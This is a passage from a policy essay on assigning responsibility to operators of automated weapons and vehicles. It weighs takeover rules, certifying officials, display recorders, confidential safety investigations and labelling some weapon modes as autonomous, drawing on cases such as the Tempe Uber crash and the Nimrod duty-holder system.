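The main objection is that protected operators will take less care. There is some evidence of this from driving. The economists Alma Cohen and Rajeev Dehejia estimated in 2004 that American no-fault laws, which limited drivers' liability for accidents they caused, had raised traffic deaths by about 10%. An earlier study from RAND, a research organisation, had found no such effect. Even if the higher estimate is right, a takeover rule would probably reduce care less, because no-fault laws weakened the incentive to be careful throughout every drive, whereas a takeover rule would apply only to seconds in which the threat of punishment could hardly make anyone react faster.

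The rule would also leave an operator answerable for everything they did before the alert. It would have protected Vasquez from blame for steering too late after a 0.2-second warning, but not for looking away from the road for much of the trip. A soldier who slept on watch would also still be answerable for that.

Armed forces also don't need to threaten punishment to get the benefit of accountability that Cummings described. They could require crews to account for every engagement, including the successful ones, even if the answers never led to discipline.

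### An official who signs for the time

Before deployment, a named official could certify how much time the weapon gives its operators, how much time crews needed in trials and how many wrong shots they stopped. The official would be responsible for those claims, which others can test, rather than for whatever the weapon did, as under the "blank check" that Champagne and Tonkens proposed.

In *What's my role?*, Ryan, Porter and colleagues (2024) make a related proposal for civilian systems. They want developers to map early on who is responsible for each safety task, so that the nearest operator does not become a "liability sink". They point out that such a map can also protect engineers, who could use it to show that they did their part diligently.

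The objection is that signing can become a formality. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, warn that organisations may treat risk management as an end in itself. One of their examples is Boeing, which argued to regulators that a subsystem's record on a military tanker was enough evidence of its safety on the 737 MAX. The airliner's version differed in important ways, and nobody told the pilots. Similarly, an official could sign for a takeover time measured with a different console or a more experienced crew. The certificate should therefore lapse whenever the software, the training or the mission changes substantially.

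Britain has tried personal responsibility of this kind in military aviation. In 2006 an RAF Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people aboard. The aircraft had a safety case, a document arguing that it was safe to fly, but Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who reviewed the accident in 2009, called it "a lamentable job from start to finish". The Ministry of Defence then set up an independent aviation regulator and a system of "duty holders", senior officers who are personally answerable for the risk to life in the aircraft they operate and can ground them.

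The duty-holder system shows that an armed force can assign responsibility this way and keep operating. Its effect on safety is hard to isolate, because the regulator, the aircraft and the pace of operations all changed in the same years. Its most useful feature for weapons is the duty holder's power to stop flying. An official who had to sign but could not delay a deployment, or pay for more crew trials, would be a more senior moral crumple zone. An official with that power may use it too often, like the drug supervisor in Chomanski's example, so a refusal to sign should also require written reasons.

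### A record of what the operator could see

Regulation No. 157 requires cars to record when the automation was on, when it asked the driver to take over and when the driver did so. A weapon could also record everything on the operator's display, the time of each alert and the information the system had but did not show. Investigators could then show other crews the same display in a simulator.

Records can mislead, though. After the Tempe crash, Polk thought the collision video probably did not show events accurately, and asked for an expert to establish what the driver should have seen. The road looked dark in the footage, but when the NTSB's investigators visited at night, they found the streetlights lit it well enough. The video had made the driver look less culpable than she was. A radar replay could make an operator look more culpable than they were, if investigators watch it on a large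 screen and already know which track to look at.

A more basic objection is that logs record the operator's actions in detail but may leave out the designer's. Uber's camera filmed Vasquez throughout the trip. Because supervisors had rarely used such footage to correct their drivers, the recording was mainly useful as evidence against her. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* warns that audit trails may "merely demonstrate control on paper", and that operators change their behaviour when they expect a later review. A crew might confirm every prompt to make the record look complete. A fair record would have to include the test results, known faults and design decisions that determined what appeared on the screen.

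Who keeps the data also matters. Electrek reports that in the Florida case, the judge sanctioned Tesla after an independent researcher recovered crash data that the company had told the plaintiffs did not exist. In the second Patriot shootdown, the battalion's recorders were not working, and the Army's claim of secrecy kept other evidence out of court. Armed forces will not publish their radar data, but they could send a sealed copy to an inspector outside the chain of command and treat a broken recorder as a reason not to use automatic mode.

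### Separating safety from discipline

People who fear punishment have reason to hide what went wrong. Civil aviation therefore separates inquiries into causes from those that might lead to punishment. Under the international rules, the only purpose of an accident investigation is to prevent further accidents. American law also bars the use of NTSB reports in suits for damages.

Of these proposals, protecting people who report their own mistakes has the longest record. In 2001 Denmark gave confidentiality and protection from punishment to pilots and air traffic controllers who did so, except in cases of gross negligence or accidents. Reports from controllers rose from about 15 a year to more than 900 in the first year. In the United States, NASA has run a confidential reporting scheme since 1976, under which the aviation regulator waives penalties for many unintentional violations if the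 person reports promptly. A joint government and industry safety team that drew on such reports estimated that US airlines' fatality risk fell by 83% between 1998 and 2008.

The Danish figures are good evidence that protection makes people report more, but more reports don't necessarily mean fewer accidents. Reporting alone can't explain the American decline, because aircraft and training also improved. Most of the reports also concerned minor errors, and a pilot who admits to flying at the wrong altitude faces much milder consequences than a soldier who has killed an allied crew.

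The US Air Force has used separate inquiries for fatal crashes. A safety board can promise witnesses confidentiality, and a second board gathers evidence that can support discipline or a lawsuit. In 1984 the Supreme Court allowed the Air Force to refuse to give confidential statements to manufacturers whom an injured pilot was suing. Under this separation, evidence of a defect, or evidence that would help a company defend itself, may stay hidden. The inquiry into the Minab strike began as a single 15-6 investigation, which is the more common arrangement.

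Families may also see confidentiality as a cover-up, particularly when the armed force is investigating itself. An independent safety body could reduce this suspicion by publishing its account of the equipment, training and orders, and keeping only witness statements confidential. Courts can still hold those responsible to account when the safety investigation is separate from the criminal one. French safety investigators finished their report on Flight 447 in 2012, and a criminal court convicted both companies in 2026 using evidence from its own experts.

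Formally separating safety investigations from blame does not control how people read the findings. The NTSB states that it does not assign fault or blame, but it listed the probable cause of the Tempe crash as the driver's failure to monitor the road, and NHPR's report on her guilty plea described that failure as the main cause. A military safety report could avoid this by listing the contributing conditions without ranking them, as the British board did for the Tornado. It could also list them by date, so that readers learn about the design decision before the crew's mistake.

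### Admitting that a weapon is autonomous

If trials show that crews can't stop a wrong shot in time, an armed force could leave them out of its safety assessment and also openly class the weapon as autonomous in that mode, even with someone at the console. A partial precedent is Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, which makes it an offence to market a car as self-driving without authorisation. That rule targets overstatement, whereas with weapons the temptation is to understate how much the machine does.

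The people who have to apply the label would dislike this. A state that has promised to keep humans in control would have to admit that in some engagements they are not, and a programme manager would face more testing. Both would have a reason to overstate how fast crews are, so someone else should run the trials. The word "autonomous" may also draw blame away from the people behind the weapon, but naming the responsible official alongside the label would make that harder.

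Some critics might fear that an armed force would use the admission as an excuse to remove the operator. Removal may be reasonable in some modes, but an operator who is too slow to stop a single shot may still notice that the system is firing at false tracks and shut it down before it fires again. The armed force could keep the operator for that task and write the job description to match.

The same weapon can give its operator plenty of time in one engagement and almost none in another, so a useful classification would apply to a mode and a type of threat rather than to the weapon as a whole. A battery might count as supervised against slow aircraft at long range and as autonomous against ballistic missiles.
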